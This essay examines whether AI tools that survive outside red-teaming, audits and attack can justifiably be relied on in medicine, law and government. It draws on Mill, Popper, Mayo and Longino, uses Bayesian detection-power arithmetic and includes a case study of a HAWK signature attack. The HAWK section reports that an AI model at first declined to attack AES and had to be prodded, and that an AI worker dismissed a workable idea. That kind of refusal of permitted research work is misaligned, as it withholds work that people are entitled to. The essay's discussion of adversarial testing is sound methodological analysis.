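# External Adversarial Scrutiny and Trust in AI Systems in Medicine, Law and Government

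## Trust, reliance and what counts as adversarial scrutiny

External adversarial scrutiny of an AI system is a deliberate search for the system's faults by people who do not answer to the company that built or sold it. They include academics, journalists, defence lawyers, specialist firms and ordinary users who have noticed something odd. In a well-known case, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites this work as an audit that revealed systemic racial bias against defendants of colour.

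When outsiders find a fault in a system, someone can repair it or stop using it. It is harder to know what to conclude when capable people attack a system for months and find nothing serious. A hospital, a court or a benefits office might want to treat that result as a reason to depend on the system. To judge whether it is a reason, and how good a one, we need to separate some ideas that people often treat as the same in everyday conversation.

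### Relying on a tool and trusting it

To rely on an AI system is to act on its output without checking it fully. A radiologist who glances at a scan that the software has marked as clear, then moves on to the next patient, relies on the software, whatever she feels about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure trust and reliance, treats reliance as behaviour and trust as a user's subjective perception, and notes that a person may have to rely on a system she does not much trust. Reliance doesn't require certainty either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, the philosopher Richard Holton holds that to rely on something happening, a person need only plan on the assumption that it will happen.

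Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what the factor is. Annette Baier's influential answer, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), is dependence on other people's good will. She imagines a local shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying, and they may count on fear of the new security guards to deter the next poisoner. But they no longer depend on the good will of the people around them, so they no longer trust them. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepted vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will. The difference between trust and reliance shows when things go wrong. Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they had never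 depended on his caring whether they knew the time.

Using an AI system seems more like relying on Kant's timetable than trusting a friend. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) takes no stance on whether an AI could be a person, but expresses doubt that a tool can have the commitments and obligations that trustworthiness requires. On that strict view, people rely on diagnostic software, wisely or not, but don't trust it.

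Critics of Baier's account object that people seem to trust strangers without presuming any good will, and that a confidence trickster depends on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Computer scientists tend to use a thinner notion of trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020), a user trusts a model when she believes it will hold to some "contract" and accepts that she is exposed if it does not. The contract might be accuracy on chest X-rays from adults, or equal treatment of loan applicants of different races. Jacovi and colleagues reserve the word "trust" for AI to which the user attributes something like intent, and allow that "reliance" may do for other automation. This thin sense is enough for asking whether testing can support dependence on a tool. It also makes people state what they trust the tool to do, which is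 useful because a model can be trustworthy for adults' X-rays and useless for children's.

Good will still matters, but it has to come from the people behind the tool, such as the vendor who decides which results to publish and the manager who signs the purchase order. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) go much further in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*. They argue that trustworthiness is a relation people live out with institutions over time, not a property a system acquires by meeting standards, and they worry that calling artefacts trustworthy hides the responsibility of the humans involved. They seem right about people's obligations to one another. But a patient also needs to know whether the software misses tumours, and a good relationship with the vendor would not establish that.

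### When trust is warranted

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness belongs to the person or thing that is trusted, and the two often don't match. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill mentions a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. She argues that such figures don't show whom anyone should trust. Trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if she places it well, and for that she needs evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. Such evidence is hard to get when dealing with strangers or specialized expertise, especially since untrustworthy people have good reason to hide what they are. Complex societies therefore build indirect sources of evidence, such as audits. O'Neill adds that the people who have to decide must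 be able to understand the result, a condition that designers of such schemes often forget. Her counterexample is the medical consent form, which patients sign without being able to follow it.

Trust in a system is warranted when it rests on good evidence that the system will do what people trust it to do. Jacovi and colleagues give a stricter, causal definition, in which a user's trust is warranted only if the system's real ability causes it, so that a change in the ability would change the trust. In their example, a user trusts a system because its interface is polished. Polished interfaces and accurate models often occur together, since both cost money, but this user would still trust the system if someone quietly made the model worse. Her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Researchers could test for this by measuring how much people trust a system, making the system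 better or worse, and measuring again. If the level of trust hardly changes, it depended little on the system's ability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which trust can be "warranted". Trust is justified when, for instance, good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when the person or thing trusted really is trustworthy. A hospital can therefore have excellent evidence for trusting a tool that turns out to be untrustworthy. Testing can justify trust in a tool but cannot guarantee that the tool is trustworthy, and it would be unfair to expect it to.

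Evidence that a system deserves trust can come from its reasoning, if a user can follow it and finds it sound, but few patients or benefit claimants will ever be able to do this. It can also come from the system's behaviour, as shown by expert opinion, a record of performance in use, or results on test cases. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on behaviour extrinsic and describe it as, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme, so the test has to be trustworthy as well as the system. They want the test cases to match the cases users will later bring, which they also describe as wanting a test that only a capable system could pass. Adversarial probing does not aim for this match, since attackers look for strange and awkward cases. Its value as evidence therefore depends on how hard it is for a bad system to pass.

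Trusting a system is also different from accepting one of its answers. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, distinguish warranted reliance from reliance induced only by how the system presents its answers. Two lawyers may both accept a correct summary of a case, one because she looked at the passages behind it and the other because it sounded confident. Counting correct decisions would not reveal this difference. Generative systems also perform unevenly, doing well on one task and badly on a similar one, and a professional may not notice when the system has moved from the first to the second. Karnatak and colleagues therefore want systems to signal their limits, let users inspect and contest answers, and take account of users' own knowledge. A clean record under attack is evidence about the system in general, but the lawyer still has to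 judge the particular summary in front of her.

### What makes scrutiny external and adversarial

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, use "external scrutiny" for any involvement of people not employed by the developer in assessing its systems, whether through audits, evaluations or academic research. The adversarial part corresponds to what they call a "searching attitude", in which the tester looks for inventive ways to break the system and doesn't stop at a fixed list of checks. They favor this approach because a fixed list is easy to game. Volkswagen, for example, designed cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them.

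Scrutiny is external when the people doing it do not answer to the developer or seller, and adversarial when their aim is to find faults. Other kinds of checking meet only one of these conditions or neither. This changes what their results mean but doesn't make the checks worse.

Internal testing can be fully adversarial, and the developer's own staff may know exactly where to look for weaknesses. But their employer decides what happens to the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points to pressure on in-house safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early when a launch date is near.

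A validation study measures a system's accuracy on a chosen set of test cases, such as several thousand mammograms with known outcomes. Even when the researchers are wholly independent, they want a fair sample so they can estimate accuracy, whereas an attacker would look for cases likely to make the system fail. The estimate is only as good as the labels on the cases, the match between the sample and later patients, and the choice of what to count.

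An audit is a structured check of a system or company against stated claims or standards. Brundage and colleagues divide the work into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it. Sources differ on whether an audit must be independent. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, acknowledges that companies can audit themselves or hire a second party to do it, but reserves the term for independent evaluations. Verma and colleagues treat internal audits as a normal category, while reporting that outsiders do not find them very credible. Under either definition, an auditor can truthfully report that a company followed every procedure it promised to follow, even if nobody has tried to break the system. But an audit can include such attempts.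 Anderljung and colleagues propose an "adversarial audit" in which several independent teams compete to draw out dangerous behaviour, ideally with pay that rewards teams for exposing flaws.

Routine monitoring logs errors and complaints as they arrive but does not search for faults. The developer or the organisation using the system usually controls the monitoring.

Some cases are borderline. When a vendor hires a security firm to attack its product, the firm's staff are outsiders trying to find holes. But the vendor chose them, pays them, and may be able to put parts of the product off limits or keep the report private. Anderljung and colleagues count all of these powers as threats to independence, so it makes sense to treat the firm's work as partly external, and more so if the contract lets it publish whatever it finds. The aim can be borderline too. A university laboratory that compares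 five medical transcription tools for a health ministry owes the vendors nothing, but it isn't trying to break the tools. It would find a rare and dangerous failure only by luck, so if it reports none, nobody should conclude that there are none.

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail by probing it as an opponent or a careless user might. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with red pieces for the enemy, which the Prussian army adopted in 1812. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to test the security of classified systems. Official definitions of AI red teaming disagree on who does the testing. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as structured testing for flaws, often in collaboration with the developer. CISA,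 the US cybersecurity agency, defines it in *AI Red Teaming* as third-party evaluation. A company that says it has "red-teamed" a product may therefore mean that outsiders tested it or that its own staff did. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also criticises the stretching of the term to cover every kind of testing.

Majumdar and colleagues dislike the emphasis on breaking things. They see red teaming as a collaborative search for blind spots that should begin before anyone writes code and should include asking whether the problem needs AI at all. This is persuasive advice on building better products, but it is less useful to an outsider who wants evidence about a finished product from somebody with no stake in it.

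Outsiders probe AI systems in three broad ways. In independent probing, specialists such as academics, investigative reporters or opposing experts choose, or at least shape, their own line of attack. Public probing opens the system to volunteers, as in the large exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. User-driven probing begins when people who use a system, or are affected by it, run into a failure in everyday life. They then start testing the system deliberately and sharing what they find.

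### High-stakes settings

How much evidence a person should want before relying on a system depends on how much harm an error would do. One thing that makes a setting high-stakes is harm that is severe or hard to undo. A tumour missed for a year has grown by the time anyone finds the error, and a person wrongly held in custody for months cannot get that time back. The European Union's AI Act lists healthcare, law enforcement and government services such as social welfare among its high-risk areas. Verma and colleagues say these areas were chosen because such systems affect safety, rights and access to essential services.

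Besides the severity of the risk, it matters whether the people exposed can opt out of the system or check what it tells them. People accept grave risks when they climb mountains or ride motorcycles, but someone whom a benefits agency's software flags for fraud did not choose the software and may not know that it exists. Amugongo and colleagues describe many AI deployments as places where users have little choice, voice or recourse. Such users are like the shopper in Baier's poisoned shop, except that the shopper knows what she is buying.

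The person who relies on a system and the person harmed by its errors are also often different people. Jacovi and colleagues mention credit scoring, where a wrong score may leave the loan officer with a default or deny the applicant a loan she deserved. A doctor can in principle check a diagnostic tool's outputs, but the tool would save her no time if she checked every one fully, so in practice she checks a sample or stops checking. Her patient cannot check them at all. Evidence that satisfies a system's buyer may therefore fall well short of what the person affected by it could reasonably ask for.

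### Older versions of the idea

Institutions used hostile testing to earn confidence long before anyone applied it to software. In an adversarial trial, each side attacks the other's evidence, on the theory that testimony which survives a motivated opponent deserves more weight. In cryptography, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and modern designers publish their methods so that rivals can try to break them. When the United States needed a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, it published fifteen candidate designs and invited cryptographers worldwide to attack them before it chose one.

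John Stuart Mill gave the general argument in *On Liberty* (1859), as part of his defence of free speech. He reasons that human judgement is fallible, and that its strength is that people can correct their mistakes, which they can do only if objections reach them. A person may therefore rely on a judgement only while the means of correcting it stay within reach. Mill says that even our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard other than "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". He distinguishes between presuming a belief true because it has been open to every challenge and nobody has refuted it, and assuming it true in order to prevent challenges. Even Newton's physics, he says, would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it.

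One of Mill's illustrations is the devil's advocate, whom the Roman Catholic Church appointed to argue against a candidate for sainthood. He is an awkward example of external scrutiny because he answered to the same Church that would make the decision. His role was closer to that of a developer's in-house red team than to that of an outside critic.

Mill is also careful about how much a belief's survival proves. If nobody takes up the challenge to disprove it, or somebody does and fails, "we are far enough from certainty still", though we have done the best we can. He can treat these two outcomes alike because his purpose is to keep discussion open. Someone deciding whether to rely on a diagnostic tool needs to distinguish them. A tool that nobody attacked has the same clean record as one that resisted a hundred skilled attackers, but only the second tool's record gives much reason to rely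 on it.

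## The argument from surviving scrutiny to justified reliance

A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool because outsiders attacked it and it held up has skipped several steps. The attacks happened in the past, on cases the attackers chose, and the hospital wants to know how the tool will behave next year with its own patients. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. If the system had a serious fault, the probing would probably have found it.
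2. The system that the testers probed is the deployed system, meaning the exact version people rely on, with its settings, safeguards, users and human reviewers.
3. Whoever controlled the findings reported them fully and honestly.
4. The developer or the deployer dealt with the faults that the testers found.
5. The failure rate that may remain is tolerable, given the stakes and the alternative, which is often an imperfect human.

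Therefore, people may justifiably rely on the system.

The argument needs all five premises. Some invented cases show what goes wrong when four of them hold and one does not.

For premise 1, suppose ten radiologists spend a weekend trying to fool a program that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays. They use pictures from their own department's fixed scanners, although the hospital will mostly use the program on blurrier pictures from portable machines. The program happens to be excellent on both. The hospital adopts it and comes to no harm, but only by luck, because the radiologists' test would not have exposed a program that failed badly on portable pictures.

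Premise 2, that the system in use is the one that was tested, can be false even when the testing was good. For example, linguists might attack a translation program for police interviews for months without getting it to reverse the meaning of a suspect's answer. A police force might then read their report and buy the version that runs on officers' phones, which has the same name but a much smaller model inside. The linguists' results would not show whether that version can be made to reverse an answer.

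To illustrate premise 3, suppose a ministry lets three universities attack a program that flags benefit claims for fraud. One team discovers that the program flags people with two surnames far too often. The vendor's contract gives it control over publication, and it releases only the other two reports. The vendor may also quietly repair the fault, but the ministry cannot tell, because it would see the same two clean reports either way.

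Researchers have also reported results selectively. In *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo recalls the case of Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who had to retract 58 papers because he had made up data. The committee that investigated him also criticised common practices in his field, such as repeating an experiment until it worked and leaving out subjects whose results were unwelcome. A vendor that commissions five tests and publishes only the one that found no problems is doing much the same thing.

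In a hypothetical case relevant to premise 4, testers find that a dosing calculator sometimes reads micrograms as milligrams, which makes the dose a thousand times too large. They tell everyone about the error, and the vendor promises to correct it in the spring release, but hospital wards keep using the winter release, which still has the error.

An example for premise 5 is a program that listens to emergency calls and flags probable cardiac arrests. Skilled testers attack the deployed version, publish everything they find and see the faults repaired. They estimate that the program may still miss one arrest in twenty. If the human dispatchers miss one in fifty, handing the job to the program will lead to more deaths. If they miss one in five, it will save lives. The same test results can therefore justify opposite decisions, depending on how often the dispatchers miss arrests.

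Comparing a program with a human involves more than comparing their error rates. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) points out that people let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think. Societies govern such experts through examinations, monitoring, liability, appeals and the power to take a licence away. A program with the same error rate as a surgeon but none of these arrangements is worse to rely on. A human working alone also has to be compared with what will actually replace them, which is often a person using the program. The paper cites an older field experiment in which AI help made consultants 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex task correctly, even though it improved their work on many other tasks.

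They also propose that one missing condition should block authorization in a high-stakes setting, however good the rest of the evidence is. The five premises work the same way, since excellent testing doesn't make up for having tested the wrong version. Small doubts also add up. If someone is 90% sure of each premise and their doubts are independent, they should be only about 59% sure that all five are true. The remaining 41% is the chance that the argument gives no good reason to rely on the system, in which case the reason would have to come from somewhere else. It doesn't mean the system is 41% likely to be dangerous.

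### What a clean result is worth

Premise 1 is about detection power, the probability that a round of probing would find a serious fault if one existed. Bayes' rule relates this to the probability that a system has no serious fault given that it passed, but the two are different and easy to confuse.

Let p be the probability of a serious fault before anyone starts testing, and d the detection power. A clean result can come about in two ways. Either the system has a fault and the testers missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or the system has no serious fault, which has probability 1 − p. (This assumes that testers check their findings well enough never to report a fault that isn't there.) The chance that a fault remains after a clean result is the share that the misses make up:

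P(fault | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If 300 of 1,000 tools have a serious fault, testers with 80% detection power will catch 240 of the faulty tools and miss 60. The 700 sound tools also pass, so 760 tools have clean records, and 60 of those, about 8%, are faulty. Testers with 20% detection power will catch only 60 faulty tools and miss 240, so 940 tools have clean records and about 26% of those are faulty. A clean record from the weaker testing therefore lowers the chance that a tool is faulty only from 30% to 26%.

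The table gives the chance that a serious fault remains after a clean result, for a few other starting points.

| Chance of a serious fault before testing | Detection power 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 23% | 7% |

The chance that a tool is faulty after surviving scrutiny depends heavily on the starting probability. A tool that was more likely than not to be faulty still has a 23% chance of a serious fault after surviving strong probing. The starting probability has to be estimated, for example from how often similar tools have turned out to be faulty, and a vendor and a sceptic will rarely choose the same figure.

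Detection power is also hard to know. Suppose a hospital thinks its testers are equally likely to have 80% power or 20%. It should then treat them as having 50%, which leaves an 18% risk of an undetected fault after a clean result. Because weak testers produce clean results more often than strong ones do, the hospital should also raise its estimate of the chance that its testers are weak from 50% to about 55%. To judge their power, it needs separate evidence, such as how many deliberately planted faults the same team finds.

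The chance of detecting a serious fault also depends on which fault it is. The same team might have a 95% chance of finding an error that shows up in one conversation out of ten, and a 1% chance of finding one that appears only when a rare drug, a rare disease and a spelling mistake occur together. An overall figure is an average over the faults the system might have, weighted by how likely each one is. Premise 1 is therefore much easier to assess when it is about a specific fault, as in "if this program missed collapsed lungs on portable X-rays more often than on fixed ones, these testers would probably have noticed."

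Adding more testers helps if they look in different places. If seven teams search independently and each has a 20% chance of finding the fault, they will all miss it about 21% of the time, so together they are about as good as one team with an 80% chance. But teams that trained on the same textbooks and use the same tools tend to miss the same things, and if they all miss exactly the same things, the last six teams add nothing.

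### Corroboration and severe testing

Karl Popper, the most famous defender of the idea that surviving attack counts in a theory's favour, rejected the use of these probabilities. He thought that science advances by making bold conjectures and trying to refute them. He called a theory that survives serious attempts at refutation "corroborated", but he did not think that corroboration makes a theory probable. He held that universal theories have probability zero, however well they survive testing.

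*Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny* (Mayo, 2006) opens its discussion with a passage in which Popper asks above all for "trying to find faults where these might be expected" given everything we know. That is good advice for anyone testing an AI tool. If image-reading programs have often misread images from unfamiliar scanners, a tester who leaves out such scanners hasn't made a serious attempt to find faults.

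Mayo's account of severe testing builds on this idea. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) writes that a conjecture passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false. This is premise 1, almost word for word. Her minimal requirement is that a claim gains no support when little or nothing was done that could have refuted it. In notes on her website, Error Statistics (2020), she adds the stronger, positive principle that passing a test is evidence for a claim if the test was highly capable of finding flaws and found few or none.

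One of her examples shows how persuasive mere survival can be. In the 1960s a fatal brain disease called kuru was widespread among the Fore people of New Guinea. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes. But the agent behind kuru and related diseases survived boiling, ultraviolet light and hospital disinfectants, all of which were known to destroy viruses and bacteria, while substances that destroy proteins did disable it. Its survival was strong evidence that it lacked nucleic acid, because researchers already knew from other cases what those treatments do to anything that contains nucleic acid. Testers of AI tools seldom have comparable evidence that their tests would detect a fault.

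Mayo objects that Popper needed severe tests but had no justification for calling any test severe. To say that a test would probably have exposed a false theory is to say that the method is reliable, and Popper rejected such claims as a relapse into induction. He admitted that corroboration is at most a report on past success and gives little warrant for future reliability. This is a serious gap for anyone who has to act. Wesley Salmon, another critic, argues in *Rational Prediction* (1981) that practical decisions often depend on predicting what will happen. Relying on a tool involves predicting how it will behave, so a hospital that followed Popper strictly would have no reason to use a tool, even if it had a good record.

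Mayo fills the gap by attaching the probability to the test, whereas a Bayesian attaches it to the claim. Two tools in the table show the difference. One had a 10% chance of a serious fault before testing and faced testers with 20% power. The other started at 30% and faced testers with 80% power. Both end up with about an 8% chance of a serious fault, so a Bayesian buyer should regard them as equally safe. On Mayo's view, only the second tool has passed anything like a severe test, and people's confidence in the first comes almost entirely from what they believed before it was tested.

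A buyer with patients to protect has good reason to want a Bayesian estimate of the probability of harm, since that probability matters to them and how the belief was reached does not. But the estimate depends on a starting probability, and the vendor usually has the most to say about what that should be. Requiring a severe test prevents the vendor from substituting confidence for evidence. A regulator could reasonably ask for both a low final probability of harm and a test that accounts for most of the reduction from the starting probability.

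*Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* objects that Mayo's definition of severity needs the probability of a result if the hypothesis is false, whereas the standard statistical tests it is meant to explain start from the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true. The supposition that a tool is not safe is very vague, because it covers thousands of different faults and doesn't specify how likely a tester is to run into any of them. Bayesians also need the probability of a result if the tool is not safe, and have to average over the same faults to get it. Mayo advises breaking a large question into smaller ones that researchers can probe severely, which again favours testing for named faults one at a time.

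### Why a finding and a failure to find differ

The claim that an AI system has no serious fault covers every input it might receive, so one confirmed serious fault refutes it, while a failed attack rules out only one possibility. In the same way, one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. In Bayesian terms, a confirmed fault raises the probability of a fault to 100%. Clean results can keep lowering that probability, but never to zero unless some test was certain to find any fault there was.

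A failure needs to be confirmed because a failed test does not by itself show what went wrong. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that when a prediction fails, the experiment shows only that there is an error somewhere, whether in the theory, the instruments or some assumption nobody thought to question. If a diagnostic program calls a healthy scan cancerous, perhaps the program is wrong, or perhaps somebody mislabelled the scan or ran last year's version. A vendor can always blame the test, and sometimes the vendor is right. Mayo thinks researchers can solve Duhem's problem by ordinary investigation, checking each possible cause separately, as a doctor can test for strep although many things cause a sore throat. Testers who want a finding to withstand challenge need to repeat it, preserve the inputs and rule out mundane explanations.

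Once other people can reproduce a fault, it matters little who reported it, even if it was a competitor with a grudge. But how much weight a report of no faults deserves depends on who was looking, how hard they tried and whether they wanted to find anything. Testers' independence, discussed later, therefore matters mostly for clean results.

A single fault refutes the claim that a failure never happens, but it doesn't by itself show that a tool should be abandoned. A hospital may reasonably keep using a tool that fails once in a million uses. How often the failure occurs has to be estimated separately, and a collection of clever attacks is poor evidence for that estimate.

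### HAWK

Cryptographers have long invited attacks on their designs, so their field is a fair place to test premise 1. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message came from its sender. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a public contest that NIST opened in 2022. NIST asked people to attack the entries. In its reminder about the second round, it explained that earlier attacks had influenced which schemes it chose and had corrected mistakes in some of the winners. HAWK's designers published a small version, HAWK-256, for attackers to practise on, and wrote that their own attempts to break the scheme gave them confidence in its settings. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) gives the general rule that the more attacks a scheme survives, the more confidence researchers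 have in it.

HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry of the lattice could roughly halve the scheme's strength in bits. They did not have such a symmetry. They wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security and gave some confidence in an assumption that the designers had repaired after an earlier attack. Pulles (2025) presented the result at NIST's conference that September, so anyone following the contest could know where, in Popper's phrase, a fault might be expected. In May 2026, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) listed HAWK among nine schemes that would go forward.

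The attack came out ten weeks later. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the symmetry. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management.

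*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that recovering a HAWK-512 key takes 2¹⁰⁸ operations, down from 2¹⁵⁰, and that recovering a key for the larger HAWK-1024 takes 2¹⁸², down from 2²⁸⁸. Nobody can do that much computing, so the attack remains infeasible against the full-sized versions. It is feasible against the small practice version, where the estimate fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less work. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength but make HAWK too slow to be competitive, and NIST now lists the scheme as withdrawn by its own team.

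Anthropic sells the model that found the attack, so it had an obvious interest in an impressive story. That interest hardly matters here, because anyone can run the code and watch it recover a key. The same announcement included a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the encryption standard used nearly everywhere, but that attack requires too much computation for anyone to run. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

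The case is weaker evidence about the detection power of those two years of review than it first seems. Testers with 80% power miss one serious fault in five, so a single miss is compatible with good testing. How the attack worked is better evidence. It required no new mathematics, and *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the blog Cryptography Engineering, describes it as a more thorough application of tools that everyone in the field already had. The post's explanation is that too few people have ever worked on these problems for anyone to be sure that no good attacks are left. The two years of expert review may have involved only a handful of specialists who also had other work to do.

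The designers' account is more favourable to human review. Leo Ducas, one of the team, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Van Gent thinks that he and Pulles were one modest step short. A human reached similar results later the same week, though knowing that an attack existed may have helped. The third round was due to last about two more years, so the reviewers might well have found the flaw before anyone relied on HAWK. If so, the contest as a whole had high detection power, much higher than that of the part already completed.

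Those near misses should also have counted before July 2026. Saying that nobody has broken a scheme leaves out most of what its attackers learned. A scheme whose attackers repeatedly fell one step short of breaking it deserves less confidence than one whose attackers made no progress, even though both remain unbroken. NIST seems to have recognized this, since its report named a fuller understanding of HAWK's relatively novel assumptions as a main remaining challenge. Testers of AI systems could report near misses too, such as an attack that got a chatbot halfway to recommending a dangerous dose before a filter stopped it.

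A strong reputation can also weaken the search for flaws. When Anthropic's researcher first pointed the model at AES, it declined to try, writing that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher in existence, and the researcher had to prod it repeatedly. On HAWK, one of two AI workers dismissed the winning idea as infeasible before the other made it work. Human experts presumably often do the same, but leave no record of it. If people stop attacking a system because it has never failed, each further year without a failure is weaker evidence of its reliability than the one before.

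The chance of finding a flaw therefore depends on who is looking and what methods they have at the time. HAWK had the same flaw in 2024 as in 2026, but the people and machines examining it had become more capable. A clean result should be reported with its date and the methods used, because it loses value as methods improve, even if the system stays the same. In late 2026, a team that attacks a medical or legal tool without help from strong AI models is less able to find flaws than it could be, and that help would cost little compared with most hospital software.

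Long survival is still better evidence than none. Even the weak testing in the Bayesian example reduced the risk from 30% to 26%, and nobody choosing between two otherwise similar ciphers should prefer the one that no outsider has examined. AES has been a standard since 2001 and has withstood every significant attempt to break it, including a good deal of secret testing by the US National Security Agency. Cryptographers also measure how close they are to breaking it by attacking versions with some of the scrambling rounds removed, and the results are much better evidence of its security than its age is. The new attack reaches seven of the ten rounds in the smallest version of AES, and even that requires 2⁸⁹ operations after getting the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing.

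People have been misled by relying on a scheme's age alone. SIKE, another scheme in NIST's post-quantum programme, got far into the process before researchers broke it completely with an attack that took an hour on a laptop. In the forum thread *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a participant warned against hurrying to patch it because "attacks always get better, never worse." In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* reported a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of lattice behind two standards that NIST had already adopted. Both standards remain secure against it, and the defender can fairly count that as a success for survival plus a safety margin. But "better than none" only ranks systems against each other, and whether the best of them is good enough to rely on still depends on premise 5.

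The argument is also stronger for cryptography than for medicine or law. A weakness in a signature scheme does no harm until somebody finds it, so a scheme that no living attacker can break is safe for now. But a program that misses tumours in one group of patients harms them whether or not any tester has noticed, so we can't justify relying on such a program just because today's best attackers found nothing.

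### Longino's conditions

The five premises treat scrutiny as an event: some people test a system, report and go home. The philosopher Helen Longino is interested in what makes criticism work in a community over years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* places this kind of inquiry in a line that goes back to Mill, Peirce and Popper. Her starting point is that data never settle by themselves which hypothesis they support. People connect the two with background assumptions, which can be personal, or so widely shared that nobody sees them. Criticism from people with other points of view is what keeps those assumptions in check. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), Longino gives four conditions that a community must meet before its agreement counts as knowledge:

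- **Venues.** There are publicly recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions.
- **Uptake.** The community does more than tolerate critics, and its beliefs change over time in response to them.
- **Shared standards.** Critics and criticised can appeal to publicly recognised standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
- **Tempered equality of authority.** Agreement comes from a discussion in which all relevant perspectives take part, and does not come from political or economic power. This doesn't give every person equal authority on every subject, whatever their training or record.

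Uptake is close to premise 4, although Longino asks for more. A vendor can repair each reported fault without learning from it, and go on believing that its testing was fine. Venues overlap with premise 3, since honest reporting requires somewhere to report. But a vendor could satisfy premise 3 by publishing a single complete document, with no place for anyone to respond. Premises 1 and 5 implicitly depend on shared standards through the words "serious" and "tolerable", but don't specify who decides what those words mean.

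Equality of authority has no counterpart. The closest is that a wider range of critics will usually find a wider range of faults, which raises detection power. Longino's reason is more fundamental and concerns the assumptions that critics share. If everyone who designs and tests a fraud-detection program assumes that a false accusation is a minor inconvenience, because a letter will sort it out, they will classify the false accusations they find as harmless, however skilled their testing.

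HAWK's contest met these conditions well. It had a public forum. The designers amended an assumption after one attack and withdrew the scheme after another. Everyone measured strength in the same units, and the community accepted a decisive result from a researcher outside the specialty. Reviewers still missed the flaw for the first two years. Longino's conditions make a community likely to listen to a good criticism, but they cannot ensure that anyone is clever enough to think of it. Conversely, a brilliant private team could satisfy premise 1 with no forum, outside voices or continuing argument. If that team found no faults, its result would be good evidence only about the faults it had considered worth looking for.

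So it seems best to keep the premises and use Longino's conditions to examine the words in them that seem uncontroversial. Consider a woman whose benefits stop because a program has classified her as living with an undeclared partner. She knows who lives in her house and what harm six weeks without money did, though she has no training in statistics and Longino's account doesn't require anyone to treat her as an expert on error rates. If the testers have no way of hearing from her, they leave out someone who could tell them that the program failed and that the failure was serious.

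## What a search for faults shows about how often a system fails

The case of the woman whose benefits stopped proves that the program can make this kind of mistake. The agency can't tell from her case whether the program makes it with one claimant in fifty or one in fifty thousand. It needs to know, because premise 5 is about whether the remaining failure rate is tolerable. To find out, someone would have to draw a random sample from all the claims the program handles, work out the right decision for each and count the mistakes.

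### Searching and sampling

Adversarial testers choose inputs that they expect to make the system fail. Suppose a team tries 200 prompts on a hospital's chatbot and gets dangerous advice from 60 of them, or 30%. The testers dropped the lines of attack that didn't work and tried more variations on the ones that did, so the 30% mostly measures their skill at attacking chatbots, not how often patients get dangerous advice. With another week's practice the testers might reach 60%, even though patients would get dangerous advice just as often as before.

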